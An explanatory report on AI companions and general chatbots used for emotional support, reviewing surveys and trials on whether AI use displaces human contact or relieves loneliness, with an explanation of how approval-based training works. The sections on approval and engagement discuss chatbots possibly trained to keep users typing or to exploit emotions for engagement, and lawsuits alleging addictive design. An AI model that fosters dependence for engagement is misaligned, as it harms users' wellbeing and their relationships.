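# AI companions, human relationships and whose interests the AI serves

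## What AI companions are and who has a stake in them

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer characters to befriend or date. General assistants, which are chatbots built for many tasks, such as ChatGPT and Claude, also become companions when people talk to them about their private lives. AI companions have been widely used for only a few years, and people still disagree about how they affect users and those around them.

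A writer in their early twenties described in The Independent how they and their best friend used to spend supper discussing problems in the friend's social life, from troubled friendships to absurd dates. Then the gossip stopped, and the friend took the same worries to ChatGPT on a laptop. The writer, who could draw on years of knowing the friend, felt "deeply offended". The complaint is common enough that Vox's *Help! My friend is replacing me with AI* (2026) offered advice to people in the writer's position. Sometimes the user notices first. Scott Criqui, a human resources executive near Kansas City who set up an AI "personal coach" for big decisions, asked in a story that Newsday carried, "Am I isolating myself unintentionally?"

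The supper story doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the friend to confide less in people. If it did, that would be displacement, which is a fall in contact with people, or in confiding in them, caused by using an AI. But the friendship may already have been cooling, and ChatGPT may have filled the gap. If she did withdraw, what did she lose, and did ChatGPT give her something that a tired friend could not? What did it tell her about the people she was complaining about? Did its training reward replies that kept her typing when she might have phoned someone? And how much should the writer's interest count, given that the writer took no part in the chats?

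Social isolation is having little contact with other people, which researchers measure by counting contacts or time spent with others. Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. A widower with one visitor a week may be content, and a student in a crowded hall of residence may still be lonely. A chatbot could therefore ease someone's loneliness for an evening while leaving their isolation unchanged or making it worse. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 participants in which researchers measured loneliness and socialising with real people as separate outcomes for this reason.

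### Companion apps and general assistants

When Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers, it told them that AI companions are like digital friends or characters, available to talk at any time, and contrasted them with assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks. That describes Replika and Character.AI well. Replika had over 30 million registered users by August 2024 and Character.AI reached 20 million by March of that year, according to figures that Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, collected. (Registered users include everyone who signed up once and left.)

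Most AI companionship happens on general-purpose assistants rather than purpose-built companion apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that UK adults used general-purpose AI more than purpose-built companions, by 68% to 5%. In an American survey, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 83% of the people classed as companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

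People often form relationships with an AI without setting out to. Pataranutaporn's team analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and found that members typically described starting with some practical use and drifting into a relationship. Those are the most popular posts in a community of enthusiasts, so they cannot show how often this happens. But Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that in ordinary use, too, long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, though the user had come for something else. This report therefore defines AI companions by how people use them, because a definition based on a product's intended purpose would miss most of these cases.

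### How many people do this

The answer runs from a third of adults to a fraction of one per cent, depending on what one counts.

Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a trial. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put AI companion use at 27% of adult internet users in the United States. Its definition was broad, covering anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used one for amusement, and only a fifth had turned to AI for company when lonely. That fifth is about 5% of adults online. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found a similar share, with 4% of US adults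 saying they use chatbots for companionship, so the two surveys agree fairly well when they ask about the same use. Pew also found that 10% of adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

Figures for teenagers vary even more widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion use as high as 70% in the United States. Wording probably explains much of the gap. A teenager who once bantered with a fictional character would be missed by a question about emotional support but could be counted by one about digital friends or characters. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a figure of 33% from Gallup's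 survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gallup's researchers added that their data could not establish whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or replaces them.

AI companionship looks less common when companies measure it by counting messages or conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study that drew on 1.5 million conversations and found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations were "affective", its term for personal exchanges prompted by an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the conversations.

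The message counts are consistent with the surveys, which count people. If a woman sends ChatGPT fifty messages in a week, forty-nine about recipes and invoices and one about a row with her mother, she counts as a "yes" in a survey, but only 2% of her messages are about a relationship. The counts also depend on how messages are labelled. OpenAI uses an automatic classifier to sort each message by what the user wants done, and its list of topics has a separate one for personal writing and communication. A request to draft a text to an estranged brother could well be counted there instead of under relationships. A newer OpenAI figure, 9% of messages in June 2026, covers the whole category of "self-expression", which combines personal reflection with greetings, games and role play. That share has more than doubled since August 2024, but the public data files give only the combined category,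 so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth comes from people confiding.

The smallest and narrowest figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The concern is emotional reliance, meaning attachment to an AI at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI cautions that such rare cases are hard to detect and that its system accepts some false alarms to catch them. Still, 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT above a billion. The estimate also doesn't cover milder cases. The classifier might never flag the friend at supper, because it reads only what she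 types and she may not mention the cancelled evening.

### How a chatbot learns what to say

A chatbot begins as a program that predicts text. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network a huge amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at guessing the next word or piece of a word. By the end it can imitate advice columnists, therapists, flatterers and many others, but it has no particular tendency to be useful. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training text. Developers usually correct this by training it further on examples of good replies.

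A rater, who may be a paid worker or a user, then compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. For example, the message might be "My friend cancelled on me again." Both replies sympathise, but Reply A offers to talk for as long as the user likes, while Reply B asks whether something might be going on with the friend. The company collects large numbers of these choices.

People cannot rate every reply a chatbot will ever write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score, and in the standard method the scores translate into a probability:

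P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, raters should pick A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In the last step, the chatbot writes replies to many messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a chatbot trained only to raise its score tends to produce odd replies that the reward model overrates. Some companies skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, some have another AI judge replies against written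 principles, and some add the thumbs up and thumbs down that users click in the app. Any rating by users or paid raters that is used in training is an approval signal.

A comparison record contains the conversation so far, two replies and the choice between them. It does not show whether the two friends had supper the following week, so a reward model trained only on such records cannot learn from that outcome.

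### Approval, engagement and wellbeing

A company can try to increase its users' approval, engagement or wellbeing. Approval is how highly users rate what they get. Engagement is how much they use the product, measured by session length, days active and subscription renewals. Wellbeing is how well their lives are going, and someone has to ask them to find out, preferably months later and with a comparison group.

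Users' approval, their continued use and their benefit often go together, but they can diverge. A clear explanation of a lease pleases the reader, brings them back with the next contract and saves them money. An answer that settles a problem for good may be rated highly but leave the user with no reason to return. Telling a user that they owe their sister an apology may do them a lot of good and get a thumbs down. People also keep returning to things they wish they used less. Kirk and colleagues cite a figure that half of Americans call themselves addicted to their phones. They are concerned that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use them for months. In the trial that followed their UK survey, participants found a model that tried to build a bond less appealing over time but grew more attached to it, with no discernible gain in psychosocial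 health.

Users' approval is cheap to collect and arrives within seconds, and the company's logs record engagement automatically, but wellbeing is slow and expensive to measure. Even a developer who isn't cynical can end up training the AI on approval, monitoring engagement and only hoping that users' wellbeing follows.

### Who has a stake

An AI companion's user wants comfort tonight, but in a year the same person may want friends who still call. These interests usually agree. When they conflict, ordinary approval training is based only on what the user wants tonight, because the user can't send back a rating from a year later.

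The company's interests can conflict. It earns more when people return and keep paying, but it also has to protect its reputation and answer to the courts. Anthropic has written that it wants to avoid AIs that exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue, whether because of their training or their makers' business incentives. Newsday reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google, among others, alleging that the companies built compelling or addictive products without proper regard for safety. OpenAI and Google have denied responsibility.

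The user's friends, family and partner also have a stake, though they don't rate anything. They could lose confidences, since 39% of the American companion users in the Elon survey had told an AI things they would not tell other people. Friends lose nothing when those are secrets that nobody would otherwise have heard. They could also lose the chance to help, as the writer at supper did. One respondent to the same survey said that giving to others is an important part of real relationships, and that an AI gains no self-worth from how its user feels about it.

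Of these users, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships. One wrote of never venting to friends about arguments with a boyfriend over how often to be intimate, and instead typing it all out to ChatGPT, which "validates my feelings with reasoning". ChatGPT receives only as much of the boyfriend's side as his partner chooses to include, and he has to live with the consequences of its answers.

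## Whether using AI reduces contact with other people

Researchers debated much the same question when homes first went online. According to the displacement hypothesis, time online replaces time with people, so contact falls. The augmentation hypothesis is that contact rises, because the technology saves people time, some of which they spend together, or lets them practise social skills that they then use. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University asked in a 1998 paper whether the internet was "a social technology that reduces social involvement", and in 2026 he co-wrote two studies of the same question about AI.

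Displacement is more plausible for AI than it was for e-mail, because much of what people did online was write to each other, while an evening with Replika involves nobody else. But augmentation is plausible too. An accountant who uses AI to finish a report by five instead of eight can be home for dinner. People can also use it to rehearse conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the full report of the MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT, in which some participants had to ask the chatbot for help with politely declining an invitation, or get it to play a colleague who kept missing deadlines. Someone who has practised such a conversation may be readier to have it. One person could gain contact in one way and lose it in another in the same week, so the overall change in contact matters more than either effect alone.

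### How an AI could take the place of people

An AI could most obviously reduce contact with other people by taking up time a user would have spent with them. But friends aren't always free, and at one in the morning the user might otherwise have watched television or slept. Use is often brief, too. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the five minutes the researchers had asked for. People on companion apps spend longer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, whose average answer about daily use fell between "10-30 minutes" and "31-60 minutes".

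An AI can also answer questions that people used to ask each other. A man who only wants to know how long to roast a chicken can ask ChatGPT instead of ringing his mother, but he then misses the family news she would have shared. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, argue that choosing a product or brainstorming ideas for work isn't inherently social but gives people occasions to talk. They cite earlier research in which even minimal exchanges, such as greeting or thanking someone, were associated with better mood and a stronger feeling of belonging.

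People may confide less in each other while seeing each other as much as before. A friend who takes her worries to ChatGPT may still come to supper, so a study that measured only how often people meet would find no change. Zhang and colleagues' participants tended to agree that they could be more open with character chatbots (an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7). Nobody has yet shown how much of what people tell chatbots they would otherwise have told a person, and none of the four main studies of contact reports a separate figure for confiding in people.

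Zhang and colleagues also suggest that human company could come to seem demanding by comparison. Character.AI is available at any hour, and its replies are about the user. A friend has bad days, wants a turn to talk and sometimes wants to eat at a different restaurant. Someone used to the chatbot might find this tiring, see the friend less and rely on the chatbot more. The worry is reasonable, but they raise it in their discussion and did not test it.

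### Taking AI away from people who already use it

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, have run the most direct test of whether AI use reduces contact with other people. Between May and July 2026, they enrolled 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. They had the comparison group abstain for one day, rather than not at all, partly to discourage participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

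Most of the participants did not have AI friends. When asked how often they used ChatGPT for various purposes, 84% gave productivity their highest rating. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of the participants said they had never used AI socially.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for 14 days than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from lonelier than half the sample to lonelier than about 46% of it. The estimate is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

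Contact changed a little more than loneliness did. In-person interaction became more frequent in the 14-day group by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 57th percentile. The 14-day group also recorded interacting with more people in daily reports, and reported slightly more social support. The evidence on time spent socialising is less clear. The average difference over the two weeks was not statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it, but the gap widened as the days passed.

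Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood, broader psychological wellbeing or hours worked. The last result counts against the augmentation hypothesis, at least in its time-saving form. If ChatGPT had been freeing up hours that participants then spent with friends, two weeks without it should have led to longer working hours or less time with friends. The researchers detected no increase in working hours, and contact went up.

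Participants' own accounts give some idea of why. At the end, the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, about 42% described little or no change, and 9% described interactions that were worse or mixed. In 19% of answers, people said they had sought out more interaction. In 8%, they mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. Another 9% credited free time or fewer distractions. People are not very good at identifying why their social interactions change, and these participants knew what they had given up, so their answers are more useful for identifying possible causes than for measuring how much each one contributed.

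Time lost to ChatGPT does not seem to have been the main cause. People who used it more each day had the most time to regain, but giving it up did not reduce their loneliness any more than it did for lighter users. The reduction was larger for people who had held an account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. That would fit with people no longer asking each other questions, since a habit of not asking colleagues could take a long time to form but only a few minutes a day to keep up.

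One weakness of the experiment is that more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group less than $6. If people with busy social lives were more likely to drop out of the one-day group, those who remained would seem lonelier and less sociable than the full group was. The estimates were similar when the researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled those who left, but this corrects only for characteristics they had measured.

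Nor could anyone hide from participants which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for a fortnight, in a study with daily questions about how many people they have seen, may decide to see more people. The study also left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, a rule that probably excluded some of the most attached users. On the other hand, about a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group broke the rules at some point, so full abstinence might have had a larger effect. Zhao and colleagues had chosen their sample size with an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations in mind, three times what they found, and another team should repeat the experiment with more people before anyone leans heavily on the number. (OpenAI paid for the participants' compensation through a grant, but had no part in the design or analysis.)

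The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment ended, at 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The former abstainers said they were still using AI less than the comparison group, though usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference. The benefit may have outlasted the abstinence, the former abstainers may have continued to use AI less, or people who felt better may have been more likely to answer a fifth week of questions.

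### Giving people a chatbot

Researchers who instead assign people to talk to a chatbot have found much less. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people recruited online to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games are a sensible comparison because people in both groups spent the time alone and typing. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

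The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions on topics such as belonging and satisfaction with friends. They also did not differ in how helpful or harmful they thought the daily task had been for their relationships. But Guingrich and Graziano don't report how much time participants spent with other people. If Replika users had seen their friends slightly less and been just as content, these measures would not have shown it.

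Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to say that it had affected their dealings with family and friends, mostly for the better, but they scored no differently on the social health questions. Either the chatbot helped in ways those questions don't cover, or people who liked it gave it credit for things it had not done.

The trial produced one result that looks like augmentation. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game group, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but their three questions were about wanting someone to talk to, wanting support and wanting company "right now". People might have scored high because chatting made them want to see friends, or because the chatbot had not satisfied their need for company. The difference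 had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), in which people who had been using chatbots socially every day reported liking time with others more over the course of five weeks. Wanting to see people is a step towards seeing them, but neither result shows that participants spent more time with others.

With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the Replika trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. Most participants also didn't keep using Replika. Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 who answered a follow-up said they had continued, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. The trial found that ten minutes a day with an app people didn't much care for had no effect on their friendships.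 This is reassuring for casual users, but we can infer little from it about someone who has talked to a Replika every night for two years.

The MIT and OpenAI trial was much larger, with 981 participants who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic they liked, which made nine groups. Because every group used ChatGPT, the researchers could compare different ways of chatting but could not test whether using a chatbot makes people less sociable, although people often cite the trial as evidence on that question.

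In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported slight differences between the groups. For example, voice users were a little less lonely than text users who had spent the same amount of time chatting. But voice itself led people to chat for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice against 4.4 with text. Matching people on minutes therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. The October 2025 revision reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

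Across all nine groups, socialising with real people fell by about 0.02 points a week on a scale from 0 to 5, and loneliness fell by a similar amount on a scale from 1 to 4. Both changes are tiny, and the study had no group that went without ChatGPT, so nobody can say whether the chatbot contributed to them. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as possible explanations.

### People who choose to use it more

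In both versions, Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT did worse. In the March version, people whose daily use was one standard deviation above the average finished the month about 0.05 points lower on the six-step socialising scale than average users who had started at the same level. They were also about 0.03 points lonelier on the scale from 1 to 4. These differences are too small for a participant to notice, but they were all in the same direction, and heavier users also reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use of it.

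The researchers didn't assign participants to use ChatGPT more, so loneliness or reduced socialising could have led to heavier use, rather than the other way around. They did account for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that lonely people used ChatGPT more and stayed lonely, but doesn't rule out the effects of changes during the month. For example, if a participant's flatmate moved out in the second week, she might socialise less and use ChatGPT more because she had fewer people to talk to and longer evenings to fill. ChatGPT would then appear to have reduced her socialising, even though the flatmate's departure caused both changes.

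Zhang and colleagues followed people for longer, and on an app where companionship is common. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about a year after their first survey. Those who had used the app most intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship and telling its chatbots personal things a year later. Intensity covers the time people spent on the app, how far its chatbots had become part of their daily routine, and how much they would miss the chatbots.

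At the second survey, the more intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Each link is weak. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time, which would take someone from the middle of the group down to about the 43rd percentile. An increase of one standard deviation in in-person time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. The indirect association, meaning the part of the link between Character.AI use and wellbeing that could run through in-person contact, is the product of the two:

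−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

On the researchers' seven-point wellbeing scale, 0.02 standard deviations is less than a twentieth of a point. They found similar results when they looked at companionship use or willingness to confide in the chatbot instead of intensity.

Zhang and colleagues call this support for displacement, but their year-long study is weaker evidence than its length suggests. They asked only one question about in-person contact, and only in the second survey, so they could not measure whether contact had fallen. A man who had always spent most of his time alone, and took up Character.AI for that reason, would add to the same correlation even if using it had not reduced his time with other people. In addition, 63% of participants did not return for the second survey, largely because they had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had tended to be less intensive users and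 to have lower wellbeing at the start. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, which again can adjust only for differences they knew about.

### Why the results can all be true

There is no reason to expect that giving a chatbot to a new user and taking one away from an established user will have equal and opposite effects. Someone who starts chatting with Replika for ten minutes a day still has all their old habits, such as asking a colleague about spreadsheets and ringing their sister on Sundays. If an AI displaces any of this contact, it probably does so slowly, as the user gets used to asking it first and the colleague gets used to not being asked. A three- or four-week trial will end before much of that has happened. When Zhao and colleagues blocked ChatGPT, they interrupted habits already in place, and people had to take their questions somewhere else the same day.

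That interruption may also exaggerate how much contact with other people participants had lost by using AI. Without ChatGPT, they had to improvise, and they may have asked people for help more often than they did before they had it. This might have worn off once they found a good search engine or a recipe book. A longer period of abstinence would help to settle this, but few people who rely on AI at work would agree to six months without it.

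Another reason the findings about heavy use are compatible with the trials is that people choose how much they use a chatbot. Less contact could lead to more use, more use could lead to less contact, or something else, such as a breakup or a night shift, could lead to both. The deactivation experiment makes it more plausible that part of the correlation is causal, since it randomly assigned people to give up AI and found that AI use can lower contact. But it doesn't support the idea that every extra half-hour a day does extra harm, because people who used ChatGPT more didn't benefit more from stopping. Its participants also mostly wanted help with tasks, so the results can't be applied directly to Character.AI.

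Together, the four studies suggest that AI slightly reduces human contact among people who have used general assistants for some time, mainly by taking over small practical exchanges. This conclusion rests chiefly on one experiment. The evidence on companion apps is weaker. It consists of a survey that found a weak correlation but lost most of its participants, and a trial that found no overall harm but was too small to detect a modest one.

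An average effect of 0.10 standard deviations could mean that nearly everyone became slightly less lonely, or that a minority benefited a good deal and the rest not at all. The participants' descriptions tend to support the second, since as many reported no change in their social lives as reported an improvement. A woman who works from home and used to ring a former colleague whenever she got stuck may have lost one of her few regular conversations by asking ChatGPT instead. A teacher who talks to people all day and uses it to write worksheets probably loses very little contact.

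## Whether AI companions relieve loneliness, and for whom

When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly, but most of those people had been using ChatGPT for work. The best experiments on using AI for company, as someone might use Replika on a bad evening, suggest that it helps, at least for that evening.

### Relief after one conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people online how lonely they felt at that moment, before and after they spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. Both drops are about a quarter of a standard deviation. YouTube made no significant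 difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

The researchers told another group that the chatbot was human. Loneliness fell by about ten points among the 32 people who believed this, so part of the comfort of company may come from thinking that someone is there. But this sample was small and excluded everyone who didn't believe the claim.

The finding that the companion and the human did about equally well is also less certain than it sounds. The groups had only 54 and 46 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The human was a stranger doing paid online tasks, and a friend might have done better. About half of the original 601 recruits failed a check of whether they had understood the questions, apparently because the check was confusingly worded. The researchers excluded them, but the results were similar when they were included.

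De Freitas and colleagues think that chatbots relieve loneliness by making people feel heard. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on the same OpenAI model but with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with an assistant that kept to formal, practical answers. It didn't fall with a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Users gave the companion an average of 71 out of 100 on questions about feeling heard, such as whether it "put itself in my shoes", and gave the assistant 25. Feeling heard statistically explained more than twice as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as the quality of its conversation did. However, participants answered these questions after the chat, so some may have rated the companion as a good listener because they already felt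 better.

Asking people about loneliness before offering them a friendly chatbot might also prompt them to report an improvement, so in a final experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among companion users and 36.9 among users of the limited bot, a larger gap than they had found before.

The psychologist Nicholas Epley doubts that talking to a chatbot amounts to connection. He told Fortune (2026) that it doesn't give people "that sense of being known by another person". His view is compatible with users feeling heard. A man might feel that Replika took in everything he wrote about his divorce and still feel that nobody knows how he is.

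The longest experiment lasted a week. Each day, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes, while 362 others only answered questions about loneliness. Companion users were less lonely after their sessions than before them, by about six points on average. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, so that decline can't be attributed to the companion.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, now describes the relief as acute, meaning that it comes with each session and doesn't build up. He also cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students who received nothing. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from this comparison whether another new activity would have helped as much.

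### A chatbot against another student

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot called Sam, text an unfamiliar first-year student, or write a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). New students were a sensible choice because many had just left their friends and families.

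The chatbot, Sam, was a strong competitor because the researchers based its design on decades of research about what makes a friend supportive. It validated students' feelings, expressed pleasure at their good news and asked follow-up questions. Students in both texting groups had to send at least one message a day but typically sent more than ten.

After two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. Texting Sam did no more for loneliness than journaling, though it eased negative mood more. With roughly 100 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect of Sam on loneliness, but not one large enough to make Sam a good substitute for another student.

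The researchers used an AI model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations and found that Sam showed more empathy than the human partners did. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that this explains why the human partners relieved loneliness more, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". On this view, both being heard and being needed relieve loneliness, so someone who offers to listen to a colleague's troubles benefits too.

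A simpler explanation is that the other student could become a friend. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that the chat rooms stayed open for a week after the trial. A third of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of the journal group. About a third of the pairs swapped contact details. Someone who has met a possible friend on campus has good reason to feel less lonely, and texting a stranger in another country might have helped less.

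De Freitas raises two objections to the trial. The human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly face to face beforehand, and he isn't sure that the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Li says her team built the chatbot, Sam, with a memory so that it could bring up, say, a barbecue from three days before, which answers the second objection. The objection about meeting face to face still stands, and it supports the idea that students responded to the prospect of a real acquaintance.

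The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt minutes after a conversation, while Li and colleagues measured loneliness after two weeks. A student could feel better after every chat with Sam and still have nobody to sit with at lunch.

### Loneliness as a signal

Li calls the chatbot a "digital painkiller", and a painkiller can be harmful if the pain was a useful warning. The psychologists Louise Hawkley and John Cacioppo, whose work De Freitas and colleagues cite, saw loneliness as a state that drives people to seek company, much as hunger drives them to eat. A student who feels lonely knocks on a neighbour's door. If the neighbour asks her in, the feeling fades because she has found company.

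Loneliness doesn't always lead people to seek company, even when they want it. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, summarise Hawkley and Cacioppo's account of how loneliness can persist, in which lonely people pay more attention to social threats and expect encounters to go badly.

An AI companion could weaken a lonely person's urge to seek company without providing the human relationships that urge can lead to. A student who gets through Sunday by talking to Replika for an hour might stay in her room, and by spring know nobody on her corridor. For this to happen, the chatbot has to ease her loneliness, and that relief has to make her less likely to seek people out. Experiments give good evidence that chatbots ease loneliness, but the evidence that people then seek less company is thin. PsyPost,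 a psychology news site, describes experiments suggesting that comfort from a chatbot can reduce the need for human support, but the participants were university students who only read imagined scenarios. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users at first reported a stronger wish to connect than the comparison group, the opposite of what we would expect if the chatbot had weakened their urge to seek company.

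Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, studied 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. The closer the bond, the more people said the relationship gave them care, closeness and belonging, but loneliness hardly differed between the groups. If companions removed the loneliness that prompts people to seek company, the most bonded users should have been the least lonely. They seem to have valued their relationship with the AI and still wanted other relationships. But a single survey can't show how lonely they would have been without the AI.

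Relief could also make it easier to approach people, since a man who expects rejection may be more willing to call his brother once he has calmed down. Rehearsing a conversation with an AI seems to help too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. So whether a chatbot isolates someone may depend a good deal on what they talk to it about.

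### Which comes first

Lonely people have more reason to seek out a chatbot. Because of this reverse causation, a survey will tend to find that people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't, even if the companions have no effect on loneliness or reduce it a little.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same people four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one survey, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots in the previous four months for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

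People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next. People whose use had increased also tended to report more emotional isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use didn't significantly predict a later fall in connection. Dunn attributes this to social connection being a more stable part of how people see themselves, and so harder to shift. The effect on emotional isolation may also be fragile, since it appeared on one measure and not the other.

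Folk and Dunn found that how much people used a chatbot in January helped to predict how lonely they were in May, even after accounting for how lonely they were in January. Because the surveys show what came first, this counts against the simplest form of reverse causation. If loneliness led to chatbot use and nothing else linked the two, chatbot use in January shouldn't improve the prediction.

Changes in people's lives, such as a friend's departure, could still be causing both heavier chatbot use and loneliness. Folk cautioned against the word "spiral" for this reason when he spoke to 404 Media. He and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves and a few other major events, and found that these didn't lead to more chatbot use, which makes some explanations of this kind less likely. Their list would not have captured a friendship that was gradually getting worse.

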